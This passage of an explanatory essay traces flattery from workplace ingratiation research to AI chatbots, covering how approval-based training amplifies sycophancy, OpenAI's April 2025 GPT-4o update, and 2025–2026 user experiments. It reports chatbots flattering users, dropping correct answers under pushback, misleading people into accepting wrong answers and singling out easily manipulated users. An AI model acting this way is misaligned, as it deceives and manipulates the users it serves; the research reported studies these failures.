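The penalty limits how conspicuous flattery can be, but not necessarily how much of it there is. In the small economic model, a manager who recognises only half of the flattery tolerates twice as much of it. A manager who relies on cues to limit flattery will therefore be stricter with clumsy flatterers than with skilled ones, and may think she has solved the problem because she no longer sees any flattery.

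The evidence for the curve is fairly good but not conclusive. The curve appeared in all three samples, though it explained only about 3% to 5% more of the variation in relationships than a straight line did. Supervisors rated three statements, one of which was that the newcomer tried to make them feel good before making a request. A supervisor who strongly agrees with this has already noticed a self-interested motive, so the rise in suspicion at high scores may partly result from the wording of the question. The researchers also did not register their predictions in advance, and they revised the one about self-interest during peer review. They had first expected supervisors to also suspect newcomers who ingratiated very little.

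### What limits a skilled flatterer

If skilled flatterers can keep cues from arousing suspicion, something else must limit them, and much of that limit is probably the work involved. To agree with an opinion that his manager expressed to someone else, the employee has to find out what it was. To praise her through her friends, he has to know them. Directors who prepare by thinking about what they share with a colleague have to do so for each colleague. An executive can do this for a few important people but not for everyone who might be useful, whereas a chatbot can adapt to each user with little extra work.

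The benefits of ingratiation also seem limited to the flattered person's network. In Westphal and Stern's study, it helped managers with boards where their chief executive sat and with boards connected to him through another director. It had no reliable effect among more than 347,000 pairings of managers with other boards.

Rivals reduce the rewards further. Kim argues that supervisors respond to how much an employee ingratiates compared with the rest of the team, so nobody gains much if the whole team is charming. Competition should also make particular tactics less effective over time. Asking for advice disguises flattery well only while most people who ask for advice want it. Business magazines published Stern and Westphal's list in 2010, and a manager who has read it has reason to question the motives of the next employee who asks for her advice.

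A flatterer who praises a manager to her friends also runs the risk that they will talk to each other. If one friend hears him praise her and another hears him complain about her, the indirect praise could harm him more than an ordinary compliment would have.

Very successful flattery can also damage the person whose favour the flatterer needs. Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, found that chief executives who received a great deal of flattery and agreement became overconfident in their strategic judgement. They were then less likely to change course when their companies did badly, which put their jobs at risk. The flatterer may therefore lose his patron, although he may well have gained a board seat by then. The study is some of the best evidence that real targets come to believe what flatterers tell them.

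The last cost is that flatterers may come to resent the person they flatter. In *Those Closest Wield the Sharpest Knife* (2017), Gareth Keeves, Westphal and Michael McDonald found that top managers who ingratiated themselves more with their chief executive tended to resent the chief executive more. The resentful managers were more likely to criticise the chief executive to journalists. Daily deference can be humiliating, and the better a manager hides his real opinion, the less chance he has to express it at work.

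This seems to contradict the finding that directors came to like the colleagues they were about to flatter. The difference may be that Westphal and Shani's directors felt a surge of admiration just before a meeting, which need not last, while a top manager has to defer to the same chief executive for years. A manager who keeps finding things to admire may avoid resentment, but one who only pretends has to live with it, and can undo years of careful praise with a remark to a journalist.

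## From computers that praise to chatbots trained on approval, 1997–2026

Human flatterers need time to learn what their target likes, and they can grow resentful after years of deference. Computers have neither problem, and they lack the motive that makes a manager doubt an employee's praise in the week before raises. Researchers at Stanford University began measuring how people respond to praise from computers in the 1990s, when that praise was little more than a sentence on a screen.

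### Praise that people knew was empty

In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) describe taking findings about how people treat each other, replacing one person with a computer and running the studies again. In one case, 22 experienced computer users learned some facts from a computer that then displayed praise of its own teaching. Half of them rated the session on the same machine and half on another across the room. Those who used the same machine rated the session more favourably on 20 of 22 adjectives, as if to spare the computer's feelings, though all of them said they would never be polite to a computer.

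*Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) used the same method to test whether people like computers that flatter them. Forty-one people worked with a computer on a guessing game about animals and contributed questions to it. The first group read praise that they believed reflected the quality of their work. The second group also read praise, but the researchers had told them that it had nothing to do with how well they did. The third group read generic feedback without praise.

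Compared with the third group, the people who knew the praise was empty were in a better mood, thought they had done better, enjoyed the interaction more and thought more highly of the computer. They responded similarly to the people who believed the praise was sincere. Nass and Yen, in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, describe what is probably the same experiment and add that participants thought the flattering computer was as smart as the accurate one.

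This design has the baseline that the early studies of human flatterers mostly lacked. On the scale used earlier for those studies, people seem to have discounted almost none of the benefit, both for liking the computer and for believing the praise. The result for belief is more surprising, because praise that arrives whatever you do contains no information, and a careful player would not have changed her opinion of her own performance. In the economic models, knowing how much of the praise is empty keeps the audience from being misled, but it did not do so for these participants.

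With only about 14 people in each group, however, the experiment could not show that empty praise works as well as sincere praise. If sincere praise raised liking by 1.2 standard deviations and empty praise by half as much, an experiment of this size would detect the difference only about one time in three. People may also have stopped thinking about the warning once the compliments started. And knowing that praise is empty is different from knowing that the speaker wants something. This computer had nothing to gain, so it was more like someone who says nice things to everybody than like a manipulator.

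Fogg and Nass also concluded that flattery from a computer has the same general effects as flattery from a person. They based this on a comparison with earlier research on flattery between people, since all 41 of their participants worked with a computer.

### When people did discount the computer's praise

Mishra (2006), in *Affective Feedback from Computers and its Effect on Perceived Ability and Affect*, repeated a 1986 study of human feedback with computers as the evaluators. When a person praises you for an easy task, you may suspect that he has a low opinion of your ability. If he criticises you for failing at a hard one, you may infer that he thinks you can do better. In Mishra's version, participants preferred praise, however easy the task. In *AI's Honey Trap*, Mishra (2024) says that participants took the computer's feedback at face value, whereas people look for hidden meaning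 when another person praises them.

Mishra's participants apparently did not ask why the computer was praising them, so they had no reason to discount the praise. People also seem not to become suspicious when a computer changes to be more like them. Nass and Yen describe a computer that changed its personality to match the user's. Users liked it more, and thought it more intelligent, than one that had matched them from the start. People would probably respond less warmly to an employee who suddenly adopted his manager's personality.

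Eun-Ju Lee, a communication researcher at Seoul National University, reported contrary results in *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes* (2008). Participants played a trivia game with a computer that they knew could be wrong. Some received only factual feedback, and others also received praise. Praise improved opinions of the computer only among women and only when a cartoon character accompanied the text. It also made participants more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less likely to follow its suggestions.

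In *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers*, Lee (2010) found the same split in a second study. Participants found the flattering computer more attractive as a social partner, but they doubted its claims more and dismissed its answers more often. When they did another task at the same time, the doubt and dismissals disappeared.

Flattery made Lee's computer more liked but less influential, roughly the reverse of the result in Chan and Sengupta's clothes shop. The trivia game probably explains part of the difference from Fogg and Nass. Lee's players had to decide whether to accept answers from a fallible source, so they had a practical reason to consider how far to trust it, whereas Fogg and Nass asked people only for their impressions. The effect of the second task also agrees with Campbell and Kirmani's research on salespeople, in which busy targets were slower to see a hidden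 motive.

In another experiment from the same 2010 paper, Lee found that people who scored low on a measure of rational thinking were less likely to accept a flattering computer's suggestions, while high scorers showed no such tendency. If suspicion came entirely from careful reasoning, the high scorers should have been the ones to resist. Some people may simply dislike being flattered by a machine, much as shoppers bristle at compliments from sales staff without thinking about the motive.

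Making a computer seem more human does not reliably make its flattery more effective. *How speech type and users' cognitive style affect social responses to computers* (2010) compared recorded human speech with a synthetic voice. People liked the computer with the human voice more and followed more of its suggestions, but the voice did not strengthen the effect of flattery.

Experience with computers doesn't necessarily help people discount a computer's flattery either. *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction* (Johnson and Gardner, 2005) summarises a 2004 experiment by Johnson, Gardner and Wiles in which experienced users responded to a computer's flattery as people respond to human flattery. They tended to believe it, felt better for it and judged the computer's performance more favourably. Inexperienced users did not respond this way. In an informal survey, most people expected experienced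 users to be less likely to treat a computer as a person.

### How far people treat machines like people

Since the 1990s, researchers have found reasons to doubt that people treat computers the same way they treat each other. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) pointed out that studies with a human comparison group had mostly found weaker social responses to computers than to people.

In *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003), Shechtman and Horowitz had 130 students discuss how to survive in a desert with a partner who replied by text. Everyone received scripted replies from the same set, but some students believed the partner was another student next door and others believed it was a computer program. Those who believed they were talking to a student made an average of 11.9 remarks that had to do with the relationship, such as compliments, advice and jibes, compared with 2.8 for those who believed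 they were talking to a program. The two groups thought the partner equally expert.

People reward human flatterers partly out of a sense of obligation. If they feel less obliged to a machine, they should reward its compliments less, although they may also be less suspicious of them. The experiment did not test flattery, so it does not show which effect is larger.

Even the politeness result may not have lasted. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* reports a direct replication in which people were no more polite to the computer that had taught them. CASA, Nass's name for the idea, stands for "computers are social actors". The paper suggests that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. If so, the response to chatbots may also fade, though the 2004 result for experienced users suggests otherwise.

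The early experiments suggest that people may enjoy a chatbot's praise even when they know it is meaningless, but will not necessarily take its advice as a result. Researchers wrote the compliments in all of these experiments, whereas modern chatbots learned to flatter through training.

### How training on approval rewards agreement

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. It first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing, and then to imitate good answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. The developer uses these choices to build a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like, and then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the model.

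If people choose agreeable answers slightly more often than equally good disagreeable ones, the preference model will learn that too. Training can then turn a small bias into a large one. Developers normally include a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. Under the standard version of this penalty, training multiplies the odds of a particular kind of answer by

exp(*δ*/*β*),

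where *δ* is how much higher that kind of answer scores and *β* is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people choose the flattering answer 55% of the time when everything else is equal, which gives a *δ* of about 0.2 in the usual preference model. Suppose also that the chatbot flatters in 10% of its answers before this stage. With a strong penalty (*β* = 1), training raises that share only to 12%. With a penalty of 0.1 the share rises to 45%, and with one of 0.05 to 86%. In this example, training with the weakest penalty turns the raters' mild preference into a chatbot that flatters in most of its answers, which none of them wanted.

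The preference model gives the thousandth flattering answer the same bonus as the first until the developer collects new ratings, whereas a manager can grow suspicious. The raters are no better able to correct for flattery, because they typically see two answers at a time and cannot tell how often the chatbot flatters. Training on approval therefore lacks the adjustment that limits flattery in the economic models.

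The best-known demonstration that this happens is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues, 2023), by researchers mostly at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They tested five chatbots from three companies. The chatbots' feedback on a piece of writing was warmer when the user claimed to like it and cooler when the user claimed to dislike it. The chatbots often abandoned correct answers when the user asked if they were sure, and one version of Claude wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

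The researchers then looked for the cause in about 15,000 human choices between pairs of answers. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, though people also favoured truthful answers. To test cases where truth and agreement conflict, the team wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions and scored them with Anthropic's own preference model. The model scored a well-written answer that agreed with the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. The agreeable answer usually scored lower than a full and helpful correction, but it still scored higher 45% of the time for the most difficult misconceptions.

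Ratings were only one cause of the sycophancy, since the chatbot that the researchers trained was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage. Further training increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. The chatbot had presumably learned some of its sycophancy from human writing, which contains plenty of polite agreement.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training chatbots on human approval also made people more likely to accept their wrong answers, by 24% for questions about a text and by 18% for computer programs, without making the answers more accurate.

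Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the trained chatbots manipulated those users and behaved normally with the rest. The speaker in Kartik and colleagues' model could not single out credulous listeners, but chatbot users often reveal a good deal about themselves in what they write. Real users may be less consistent and harder to read than simulated ones.

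### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest real-world case involves GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT for most users in early 2025. OpenAI described what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, and in the longer and more candid *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

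OpenAI did not explain what went into the main signal. But the new signal gave more weight to the opinions of the people ChatGPT was flattering, and research on human flattery suggests that people are poor judges of flattery aimed at them.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a controlled comparison seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which was not on their list of things to check. None of the company's tests before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the experts' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

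OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was praising everything they wrote. One user on OpenAI's forum objected to "absurd, unearned praise" and called it manipulation. On Sunday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the chatbot's personality had become "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night the company changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

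OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the update had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Bloomberg reported that ChatGPT had encouraged a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article on the update, retold the case. By 30 April, several journalists had contacted the software developer Simon Willison about the episode, according to his note on it.

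### Ridicule and ratings

Users' suspicion probably helped to end the flattering update within four days, but it did so through public complaints. In the economic models, each listener withholds the reward, which here would have meant users no longer pressing thumbs-up. There was no sign of this in the controlled comparison, and the update had made thumbs-up ratings part of the training. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the *New York Times* in November 2025 that users in OpenAI's tests had also been more likely to come back to the new version each day.

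Public ridicule of a chatbot's flattery can coexist with private satisfaction because the people who mock it and the people who like it may be mostly different. OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If one in 10,000 of them had complained in public, there would have been 50,000 complaints, enough to look like widespread anger even if almost everyone else was content or indifferent.

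When people share screenshots of a chatbot's replies, they can also see how often it flatters, which no single user can observe. A user who hears that her business plan is brilliant may believe it, since it might be, but a reader who sees the same verdict on twenty bad plans knows how little it means and suspects the source. Mishra had warned a few months earlier that people talk to chatbots alone, with no shared experience that would help them spot manipulation. For a few days in April 2025, they had that shared experience on social media. The people reading the screenshots were also bystanders, who usually judge flattery more harshly than the person being flattered does.

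Users might have begun to rate the flattery poorly if OpenAI had waited, since compliments that please at first may grate within days. In its first account, the company blamed its focus on short-term feedback, which did not fully allow for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. User feedback helped convince the company that weekend that there was a problem, but neither account separates thumbs-down ratings from complaints or gives figures for either. It isn't clear, then, whether ordinary users were coming to agree with the critics.

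The flattery was also unusually clumsy. ChatGPT lavished praise on trivial questions, and the change came overnight. The episode therefore shows a limit on conspicuous flattery, but a subtler update might not have provoked the same reaction. A slower one would have been harder to notice, because users would have had no clearly different recent version to compare it with.

### What companies have measured since

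OpenAI's own measurements indicate that a milder level of flattery survived the episode. In August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and published test results for the new model in the *GPT-5 System Card*. Months after OpenAI withdrew the April update, GPT-4o still scored almost three times as high for sycophancy as the main GPT-5 model. The withdrawal had satisfied most critics even though this much sycophancy remained.

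Anthropic published comparable results in December 2025, in *Protecting the Well-being of Our Users*. In an automated audit, one AI system played the user and another graded the conversation. Anthropic also ran a harder test, placing its newer models partway through real conversations where an older model had already been too agreeable, to see whether they would change course.

| Company and test | Result |
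|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025: score for sycophancy on sample conversations | GPT-4o 0.145; GPT-5 0.052, or 0.040 for the version that reasons at length |
| OpenAI, August 2025: answers to real users in early trials of GPT-5 | Sycophancy 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users |
| Anthropic, December 2025: automated audit | The Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 |
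| Anthropic, December 2025: taking over a conversation that was already sycophantic | Haiku 4.5 changed course in 37% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Opus 4.5 in 10% |

Each company designed and graded its own tests, so the figures cannot show which company's chatbot flatters less. They are better evidence of improvement within a company, though both companies have since released newer models. The last row is a reason to be cautious about the large improvements above it. A chatbot that rarely starts flattering may still continue once a conversation has turned sycophantic, and this probably does the most harm in long conversations about personal matters. Anthropic attributed the poor result partly to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy.

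A 2025 experiment at Oxford provides independent evidence for that trade-off. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained several models to sound warmer. The warmer models made more factual errors and were about 40% more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. So training a chatbot to be friendly may also make it sycophantic, even if the company never rewards flattery.

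Outside researchers still found a large gap between chatbots and people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that AI models approved of users' actions 49% more often than other people did. This comparison gives a human baseline that the companies' scores lack, though people who answer strangers online may be harsher than a friend would be.

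### Whether flattery keeps users

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and some users protested. Many said that the new model was cold and that they had lost a companion. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. On 15 August it made GPT-5 warmer, adding small touches such as "Good question", and said that its internal tests had found no increase in sycophancy.

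Users complained in April about too much praise and in August about too little warmth. These may have been different users. Some may also have disliked April's extravagant compliments but enjoyed the milder encouragement of the version that followed, which would fit the evidence that supervisors respond best to moderate ingratiation. Altman said in an August interview that some users had asked for the old "yes man" style back because nobody in their lives had ever supported them. These users may know the praise is unreliable and want it anyway, as Bénabou's model of comfortable beliefs would predict.

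The protests don't show how many people would leave a chatbot that flatters less. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when GPT-5 appeared and about 800 million two months later, so the less sycophantic model did not drive the public away, though ChatGPT might have grown faster with a more flattering one. According to the *New York Times* report, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the safer version was not connecting with users, and the company set a target to increase daily use.

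In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This suggests that attachment to the old model was intense but rare, although the figure understates demand because only paying customers could choose GPT-4o, and they had to select it in place of the default. It is also weak evidence about flattery, since people gave other reasons for staying, including the model's usefulness for creative work.

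Researchers have to vary the flattery and keep everything else the same to separate its effect from those of warmth, habit and other differences between models. When Cheng and colleagues did this, people who received sycophantic answers were more willing to use the chatbot again.

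## Whether users distrust flattering chatbots: experiments of 2025 and 2026

People who go back to a flattering chatbot may still doubt what it tells them, just as a manager can enjoy a compliment without believing it. In 2025 and 2026 several teams tested whether people notice the flattery, trust such chatbots or follow their advice. The two largest experiments seem to contradict each other. In one, approving advice made people surer that they were in the right, while in the other, advice from an agreeable chatbot made people less attached to their first opinion.

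### Approval that people trusted

In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 AI models approve of what a user has done or plans to do, counting only replies that took a clear side.

In response to 3,027 requests for advice, people approved in 39% of cases. The paper gives the models' rate as 48% higher, which probably means percentage points, because its chart shows differences from the 39% baseline. The models would then have approved in about 87% of cases, compared with about 58% if the 48% were a relative increase. The paper's overall figure of 49% has the same ambiguity.

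The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts on which readers had ruled against the writer, and the models approved of the writer in 51% of these cases. This part of the study does not show how often the models blame people whom readers excuse. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models' approval rate was 47%.

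Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to see how approval affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or said they were in the wrong. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with one of two chatbots. One was approving and endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do. The researchers had told the other to be critical but polite, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

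The table shows how far the approving reply raised or lowered each rating compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, adviser's label also varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far in the right they felt | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
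| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who received approval rated the adviser more highly on every measure, so there is no sign that they discounted the approval. Participants often described the approving models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that varied the adviser's label, approval also had more effect on those who thought the adviser was objective. A chatbot's approval may seem neutral because the chatbot has nothing obvious to gain from a user's quarrel with a friend.

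The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts. Willingness to make amends fell by 10% in the live chats, compared with 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes. People already have an opinion about a quarrel they have lived through, so a single conversation probably changes their minds less. Participants mostly reported what they intended to do, but the researchers also examined the messages they wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

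The experiments had no group that received neutral advice or none at all, so it is hard to tell whether approval or criticism caused the differences. The researchers say that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, people felt about 5.2 out of 7 in the right after approval and 4.2 after criticism. If they had started at 5, most of that gap came from criticism lowering their score, but if they had started at 4, most of it came from approval raising it. The gain in trust is also ambiguous, since people may simply have disliked the critic. Drachman and his colleagues' experiment on human praise had the same weakness when it compared a flatterer with people who criticised.

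Accounts of the study based on the October 2025 preprint give slightly different numbers. There, Cheng and colleagues put the models' excess approval at 50% overall and 47% for requests for advice. They also reported only two experiments, with 1,604 people. The journal version has the same effects for those two and adds the experiment that varied who people thought was advising them.

### The same advice from a person or an AI

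In the added experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from another person and others that it came from an AI system. An AI system had written all the replies, so only the label differed.

When the label led people to believe the adviser was an AI, they rated the reply lower, trusted the adviser less and were less willing to ask it again. The largest difference, 1.09 points, was in trust in the adviser's integrity. But the label did not reliably change how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends.

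People seem to have trusted AI advice less whether it approved or criticised, rather than being suspicious of approval in particular, so this isn't quite the ingratiator's dilemma. Neither label suggested that the adviser had a motive to please. To test the dilemma directly, the researchers would have had to tell some people that the adviser gained from being liked.

The experiment could also easily have missed a moderate effect of the AI label, such as a one-fifth cut in the boost that approval gave to people's sense of being right. Judging by the published margins of error, it had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the cut was around 40% or more. The result does rule out a large discount from knowing that the adviser is an AI.

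### Praise that gives agreement away

People did become suspicious in an experiment that separated praise from agreement, which often occur together in flattering chatbots. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026), 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with one of four versions of a chatbot, for about six minutes on average.

All four versions of the chatbot began with a balanced account of the benefits and risks, then asked for the participant's opinion. Two then shifted to agree with the participant, giving supporters only the benefits and sceptics only the risks, while the other two kept presenting both sides. Within each pair, one version praised the participant with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!" and the other kept a professional tone without praise.

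Participants then rated how artificial or insincere the chatbot's replies seemed, and whether it was pretending in order to please. Sun and Wang turned these ratings into an authenticity score, with 7 the most authentic.

| Chatbot's tone | Kept to both sides | Came round to the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the user | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Changing its stance to agree with the user lowered the praising chatbot's score by about half a point and raised the neutral chatbot's by about 0.4. An experiment that varied only agreement would have found almost no effect, because the two changes nearly cancel out.

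This is the clearest evidence that people discount flattery from an AI, because only the flattery could have caused the difference. The researchers mentioned no motive, and every participant used the same underlying model, so suspicion must have come from cues in the conversation. Changing sides suddenly is one such cue, but people seem to have held it against the chatbot only when it also praised them. Among those who received both praise and agreement, 26 wrote sceptical comments. One compared the chatbot to a human "yes man" whom people tend not to take seriously.

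People whose chatbot agreed with them in a neutral tone could find a more flattering explanation for the agreement. One man wrote that the chatbot seemed to agree because he was making good points about driverless cars, and that he didn't think it was programmed to agree. As with human flattery, he may have believed this out of vanity or simply because he thought his arguments were good.

The experiment also shows that a chatbot can avoid the discount by dropping the compliments and continuing to agree, a change the researchers made by rewriting a few lines of instructions. The chatbot that agreed without praising may also have been the best at confirming people's opinions. About 73% of its users kept or strengthened their original view, compared with 68% for the agreeable chatbot that praised, 60% for the balanced one that praised and 57% for the balanced one that didn't. With around 50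 people in each group, these differences could be due to chance, and opinions hardly moved overall.

The evidence on trust is weaker than the evidence on authenticity. Sun and Wang estimated that the loss of authenticity lowered trust by 0.12 to 0.16 points on seven-point scales, depending on the kind of trust. But praise also made the chatbot feel more like company, which they estimated raised trust by 0.16 to 0.27 points. A chatbot that both praises and agrees may therefore seem less sincere and still be trusted about as much.

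The central result is also modest. The combination of tone and agreement explained about 2% of the variation in authenticity, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Participants rated the praising chatbots as only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 against 4.81), which is surprising if praise made people so suspicious. However, Cheng and colleagues found weak evidence of the same pattern when they varied the tone of a reply to an imagined dispute. Approval seems to have increased trust in the adviser's integrity less when the style was warm and human-like, though this difference was barely statistically significant. The warm style did not reduce approval's effect on people's sense of being right.

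### Who notices

If suspicion depends on cues, a chatbot that agrees without lavish praise may arouse very little. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested this with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student had to fix two faulty programs, using a different chatbot for each. One chatbot, as instructed, backed up the student's theories about what was wrong, even mistaken ones. The other had no such instruction and usually corrected mistaken theories.

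The students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in a program's performance with the corrective chatbot, but only 5% with the sycophantic one, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They spent about 47% of their time following unhelpful advice from the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% for the corrective one. Yet they rated the two about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable.

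In interviews afterwards, half of the students said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots. Another five had noticed something unrelated, such as formatting or the depth of the explanations. Only seven described anything like sycophancy, and one of them wondered whether their own way of asking questions had caused it. Some of the others attributed the difference entirely to their own questions, including one who had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot and thought the reason was having asked it irrelevant or uninformed questions.

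Twelve of these students told the researchers about real chatbots that had given inconsistent answers in order to agree with them. Four of those twelve recognised sycophancy in the experiment, compared with three of the other twelve, so knowing about the problem beforehand made little difference. Some students said they treated an upbeat, agreeable tone as a warning sign, but this was a poor guide because the corrective chatbot could also call an idea great before explaining what was wrong with it.

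Students can't easily check advice about things they don't understand. The researchers also made sycophancy more likely by having everyone write down theories before consulting the chatbot, since a chatbot can't agree with a user's view before she has revealed it. In earlier trials, the two chatbots behaved much alike when people asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the program. The sample was small, so the experiment is better evidence that people can miss severe sycophancy than of how many usually do.

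Other users detect sycophancy and complain about it at length. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, written in the second half of 2025. Some users recognised sycophancy by stock phrases at the start of an answer. Others tested for it by submitting ideas they knew to be bad, asking the same question in two ways, pretending to be someone else or putting the question to a rival chatbot.

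By testing a chatbot with bad ideas, a user can estimate how often its praise is empty. She rarely has such an estimate for human flatterers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she submits ten business plans she knows to be hopeless and the chatbot praises nine. If she thinks 30% of her real plans are good, and the chatbot praises all the good ones, she should be only about 32% sure that a plan it praises is good, barely more than before she asked.

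Noticing flattery didn't always turn people against it. The researchers roughly estimated from the words people used that 10% of the discussion was favourable towards sycophancy or similar behaviour and 9% was critical. Some people valued the reassurance during illness, loneliness or the end of a relationship. Others told the chatbot to be critical, learned to skip over the compliments, or switched to another company's product. One user described losing all motivation for a project after realising that the encouragement behind it had been flattery.

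These discussions can't show how common suspicion is. Noshin and colleagues found them by searching for 73 terms related to sycophancy, so people who had never noticed it were unlikely to be included. People who post on a forum about ChatGPT are also probably more interested in how it works than most users are. Bo and colleagues' study of students is better evidence of how people respond when nobody has raised the subject.

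### Agreeable advice that changed people's minds

Sycophancy may not harden users' opinions, even if most users don't notice it. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), AI advice moved people away from the direction they were already leaning. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the advice to push people further in that direction.

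The economists gave each of their 1,510 American participants ten decisions from a set of 30. They took the set from an earlier study so as not to choose cases that suited them. The decisions included how to invest money, how much tax someone owed and how much of $3 to share with a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions without help and others after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes. For a third set of decisions, the chatbot was instructed to help them feel confident about the way they were leaning.

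The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by several measures. It agreed with and flattered people on average in all 30 tasks, and 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other AI models, and the ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model.

Conlon and Schwardmann measured the effect of the advice by comparing the final choices of people who had been leaning in opposite directions, such as those who had meant to send little and those who had meant to send a lot in the money-sharing task. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between such groups by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with no chatbot. The gap narrowed by a statistically significant amount in 10 of the 30 tasks and widened significantly in only one.

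The gap seems to have narrowed because people followed the chatbot's arguments, whichever way those pointed, and not because they distrusted its flattery. When the chatbot was more sycophantic, most of the narrowing disappeared, and the gap was no longer reliably different from the gap without any chatbot. If users had noticed the flattery and reacted against it, more sycophancy should have moved them further from their first leanings, as many of the experts who expected the gap to narrow had implicitly predicted.

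The arguments themselves offer a better explanation. Using a list of the main considerations for and against each choice, the researchers recorded which ones each chatbot mentioned. Their results imply the following approximate rates. (The paper's own figure for the ordinary chatbot's bias, 29 percentage points, adds together the gaps for people leaning each way.)

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
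|---|---|---|
| Chance of raising a given argument for the user's leaning | 40% | 45% |
| Chance of raising a given argument against it | 26% | 15% |
| Arguments for the leaning in an average conversation | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Arguments against it in an average conversation | 0.9 | 0.5 |

People who lean towards a choice have usually thought of some reasons for it, so arguments against it are more likely to be new to them. Suppose, with invented percentages, that a user has already thought of 70% of the arguments for her leaning and 20% of those against it. The ordinary chatbot would give her on average 0.4 new arguments for her leaning and 0.7 against it, so she would tend to move away from it. The more sycophantic chatbot would give her about 0.4 of each, so she would stay roughly where she was. The pattern in the experiment could therefore arise even if no one distrusted the chatbot.

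There is fairly good evidence that people learned something. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved their accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. They also felt more confident in their decisions, but this is weaker evidence because an agreeable adviser can make people confident without teaching them anything. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that the results came from extra time to think or from people resisting the chatbot.

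Users could still have discounted the chatbot's agreement to some degree. An objection from an adviser who nearly always agrees with you is more convincing than one from a habitual critic, so users who had noticed the chatbot's agreeableness might have given its objections extra weight. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of hearing a new argument.

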